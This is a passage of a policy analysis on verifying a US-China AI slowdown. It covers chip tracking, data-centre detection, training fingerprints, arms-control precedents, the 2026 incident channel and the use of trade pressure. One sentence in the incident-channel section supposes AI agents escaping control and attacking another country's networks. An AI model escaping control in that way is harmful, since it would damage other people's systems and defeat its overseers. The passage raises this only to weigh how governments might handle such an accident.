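If both countries have stopped completely, the American lead is roughly the time China would need to catch up by cheating. But the United States would also need time to restart. If that took two months, inspectors would have only the first month of a three-month lead to detect cheating. To meet the 90% standard, they would then need a 90% chance of detecting it each month, up from 54%. With a 12-month lead, the required monthly chance would rise only from 17% to 21%. A wide lead therefore makes an agreement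 easier for the United States to police, but no easier for China to accept.

China would have no such lead to protect it, because American cheating would widen a gap that already exists. It would have to catch violations sooner, but might find them easier to catch. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, and journalists, shareholders and disgruntled employees all watch American companies. During the Cold War, this difference in openness led the United States to favour inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them.

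Recursive self-improvement would shorten all these times. If AI doubled a cheating lab's research speed, a violation that would have taken a year to give the lab an advantage would take six months. An agreement would therefore be easier to police if the two governments made it before such a speed-up.

### What inspectors could see

| What they check | What they could observe | What they could miss |
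|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Factory output, sales and serial numbers | Smuggled chips and stocks from before the agreement |
| Large data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and deliveries | What the chips are computing |
| Power use | Substations and electricity records | Small sites, or large projects spread over several sites |
| Training runs | Logs from chips, checked against a developer's records | Runs on undeclared chips |
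| Staff | Hiring, travel and publications, plus interviews | Secret teams, and research that AI does |
| Better algorithms | Very little | Almost everything, until a new model appears |
| Stolen weights | Signs of a break-in | A copy that runs on ordinary servers |

Chips are a good place to start verifying a slowdown, because few companies can make advanced ones and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, but they would have to count very accurately. An inspector who accounted for 98% of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026 might still miss the equivalent of 32,000 H100 chips, enough to complete a frontier model's 10²⁶-operation training run in three months.

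A cluster that size would also be fairly easy to hide. With cooling, 32,000 H100s draw perhaps 45 megawatts, which is not unusual for an industrial site. A data centre that uses a gigawatt is much harder to disguise, because it needs large power lines and a lot of cooling. Outsiders could therefore detect the biggest projects by satellite, without entering them.

Smaller clusters are even easier to hide but too slow to matter much at first. A cluster of 3,200 H100s would take two and a half years to complete the same run. If better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold, the same cluster could do it in three months. A ceiling on training compute would therefore have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would allow models that take 8 × 10²⁶ today.

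To learn what declared chips are doing, inspectors need evidence from the chips themselves. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would take a sample of chips, compare the fingerprints with the record, and repeat parts of the training in a facility that both sides trusted. They could then confirm what a chip had been used for without taking away a copy of the model. The method depends on chips that their owners can't tamper with, and it doesn't cover chips that inspectors don't know about.

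Training is also harder to tell from ordinary use than it was in 2023. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro largely through reinforcement learning, so an agreement that limited only pretraining would have missed most of the improvement. The 15% cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean modelled would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to decide whether a company's AI agents were improving its next model, testing its safety or writing software for a client.

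Staff can reveal secret AI work that monitoring buildings would miss. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred a secret bomb project. Leading AI researchers who suddenly stopped publishing or attending conferences would be a similar clue. Protected whistleblowers would be more useful, but they would take greater risks in China than in the United States. Both sources of evidence will become less useful as AI does more of the research.

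Ideas and stolen models are the most serious gaps. A researcher can carry a better algorithm in their head, and a portable drive can hold the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but satellites can't detect either. An agreement could therefore limit how much computing power each country puts into very large projects, but it couldn't directly limit how fast AI improves. How much the limit on computing power would slow progress depends on how much progress still requires large projects, and Kaplan's disclosures suggest that less of it does than outsiders had thought.

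### Comparison with earlier arms control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why states manage to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They examine how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

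| Activity | How visible it is | How separable it is from civilian work |
|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear material | High: plants are large, few and slow | Fair: inspectors can account for the material |
| Making chemical weapons | Medium: stockpiles are bulky, but factories look ordinary | Fair: samples can reveal banned substances |
| Making biological weapons | Low: a small laboratory is enough | Low: vaccine work uses similar equipment |
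| Training very large AI models | High, from power and construction | Low: the same chips serve customers |
| Improving algorithms or copying weights | Very low | Very low |

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of nuclear material because it is more visible than the later work of building a weapon. Coe and Vaynman point out that turning the material into a weapon is quick and resembles ordinary explosives testing, so a ban on that step alone would require inspections at many military bases. The nuclear deal with Iran accordingly included thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The equivalent for AI is to monitor chips and large data centres, and accept that inspectors won't see much of what happens inside a lab. Unlike nuclear material, however, a trained model can be copied, so a country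 that has trained or stolen one can run as many copies as its chips allow.

Chemical weapons control is a moderately encouraging precedent. The 1993 convention set up routine inspections of a large civilian industry, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The Soviet breach of the biological weapons convention shows the risk of relying on promises that nobody checks, but it doesn't show that inspections would have failed.

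The arms agreements that worked best often covered weapons that outsiders could already see. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers could limit large warships because these took years to build in open dockyards. They failed to limit air forces because an aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military production. A Soviet-American freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. SALT I did not require either side to let in inspectors.

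The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a more useful precedent for AI, because satellites could not keep track of mobile missiles and each side had to admit inspectors. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility, with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to think that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide its waste and incompetence. Shavit's fingerprints are also meant to show compliance without revealing secrets, but engineers would have to show that they work on chips in a rival's hands.

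A neutral inspectorate could also help by reporting only whether a country had complied. Both governments would have to trust it, and Beijing has a reason not to, because the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq. The two countries could also limit civilian activity. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have verified a ban on all motor vehicles more easily than a ban on military ones, if they had been willing to give up cars. Similarly, a cap on all large data centres would save inspectors from judging what each one was for, but both countries would lose much of AI's economic benefit.

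*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) rates AI as less favourable than the successful arms control cases on most of eight dimensions. Its index of coordination difficulty also rates AI as harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons and climate change. A computer has checked the paper's proofs and the index's arithmetic, but the input ratings are the author's judgements. They are reasonable for AI as a whole, although an agreement limited to very large training runs would probably score better. An analysis in *War on the Rocks* finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so bad relations between Washington and Beijing don't rule out an agreement.

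### Beijing's reply to the September proposal

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 called for coordination with China and for tighter controls on its chips. China's commerce ministry responded to the proposed controls by calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported on 14 September. The ministry was treating a company executive's essay as evidence of American policy.

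Chinese researchers quoted in the state press made more specific complaints. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually require cooperation with China but wanted to slow China down and widen the American lead first. That is a fair description of the plan. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

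The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive AI development, according to Qi. He didn't say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

Beijing's reply is therefore good evidence that China rejects a slowdown combined with new chip controls, but it gives little evidence of whether China would accept one without them. It also may not show what officials think of Amodei's safety concerns, because the ministry had an obvious reason to attack a proposal to cut off Chinese companies' access to chips. The US government had not adopted the proposal, so China had no official offer to refuse.

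Chinese suspicion of safety talks predates the essay. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, written for Townhall around the time of the May summit, Mark Beall describes telling someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the person replied. One remark from an unnamed person is weak evidence, but it shows why Americans who see the Cold War precedent as a story about avoiding nuclear war shouldn't assume that Chinese officials find it reassuring. Someone in Beijing may see a superpower that signed agreements with Washington and then collapsed.

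### The talks of autumn 2026

A week after the essay, the two governments discussed AI anyway, during the eighth round of their trade talks, in the United States. China's commerce ministry called it their first dialogue on AI within those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent pressed for a way for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

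Trump and Xi approved the idea at their Washington summit later that week and set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official texts, which are nearly the same. Both governments promised to exchange views on "risks and benefits" but did not promise to limit anything. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Though trivial, this difference is a reason to compare both governments' accounts before relying on either.

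Neither the United States nor China said what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November they still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

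An incident channel lets each government decide what to reveal, so it largely avoids the problem of inspections but can't verify a slowdown. It could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a swarm of American agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call might persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not an act of war. But a country that admits to losing control of a very capable system also reveals that it has one. In Haotian Ding's model, labs with the most valuable leads stay silent more often for this reason, and governments might do the same.

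The next exchange was due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his account, which describes no way to check compliance.

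By early December neither the US nor China appeared to have published an account of their dialogue's November exchange, so it is unclear whether officials compared testing methods or settled how the channel would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but Bessent's account doesn't describe one.

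The military pledge extends a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge would be very hard to verify, since a commander could put a weapon under AI control by changing its software. However, neither government wants its own weapons to start a war by mistake, so both have some reason to keep the promise without inspections. A hostile government would have the same reason to sign, so the pledge is weak evidence of peaceful aims.

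Washington seems to want protection from accidents without limits on its own speed. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

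Xi's position sounds more favourable to an agreement, but China risks little by talking about coordination while Washington is refusing limits, and such talk helps it look responsible to other countries. Beijing would reveal much more about its intentions by offering to register its large data centres or admit inspectors in return for equal American steps. There is no public sign that either government has made such an offer. The talks therefore don't show whether China would accept a verified slowdown.

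The Shenzhen talks show that competition over chips need not end the dialogue. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day the leaders met, and they still greeted each other warmly. The trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Publishing a definition of an incident or naming the officials who will handle alerts would be a sign of progress.

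### Using pressure to get an agreement

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling", that is, to restrict trade that China depends on, so that Beijing prefers a mutual deal. Goldstein and Salib had already argued for cancelling the race, and here they add a way to persuade China to agree.

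The claim about second place is plausible, because an equal slowdown would keep China behind for longer and its leaders would have to defend that at home. A deal could instead let China catch up gradually. If the United States led by eight months, it could run at half speed and China at three-quarters speed, which would close the gap in 32 months. That would give both countries time for safety work and inspectors time to prove themselves. But Washington would have to give up its lead and the protection against cheating that it provides.

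Threatening to throttle China if it refuses an agreement might persuade it to sign. Suppose losing the race is worth 0 to China and winning it is worth 100. If China has a 25% chance of winning, racing is worth 25. Suppose also that a fair agreement is worth 40 if the United States keeps it and 0 if the United States breaks it, and that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that Washington is hostile and would break it. The agreement is then worth 20, less than racing, so China races. If throttling would cut China's chance of winning to 15%, racing would be worth 15, less than the agreement, and China should sign.

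The objection is that the threat changes what Chinese leaders believe. Suppose a hostile United States would make such a threat with a probability of 0.9, and one that sincerely wanted a mutual slowdown would make it with a probability of 0.5. Chinese leaders who thought there was a 50% chance that the United States was hostile would then raise their estimate to 64%. The agreement would now be worth about 14 to China, slightly less than racing under pressure, so China would refuse after all. The numbers are invented, but they show how a threat can make racing less attractive and still fail, because it also makes the agreement less attractive.

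Some evidence supports the objection. Beijing treated Amodei's combination of pacing and chip controls as a plan for American dominance. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. Thorbecke argues that the two governments should keep AI safety apart from their economic contest. But they held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, which makes it easy for either side to bargain with safety.

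A threat also has to involve taking away something China values. China has ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows it to buy, which Bessent attributed to its efforts to develop its own. Access to foreign data centres probably matters more, since Moonshot expects to release major models half as often without it. But the United States restricted that access in November without publicly asking for a slowdown in return. If the restriction will stay in place whatever China does, it gives Beijing no reason to agree to a slowdown. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American controls as caught between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and predicts a compromise between the two. Goldstein and Salib's plan would require Washington to enforce the controls strictly and still be willing to lift them.

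The threat would be less alarming if the United States accepted the same limits and inspections it demanded of China, and said exactly which restrictions it would lift and when. A government that wanted only to hold China back would be unlikely to make that offer. In the example, China would sign if the offer brought its suspicion back down to 50%. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Inspectors might be able to provide enough evidence to replace trust for very large training projects, but not for algorithms and stolen models, so each government would still rely partly on guessing what the other was doing.
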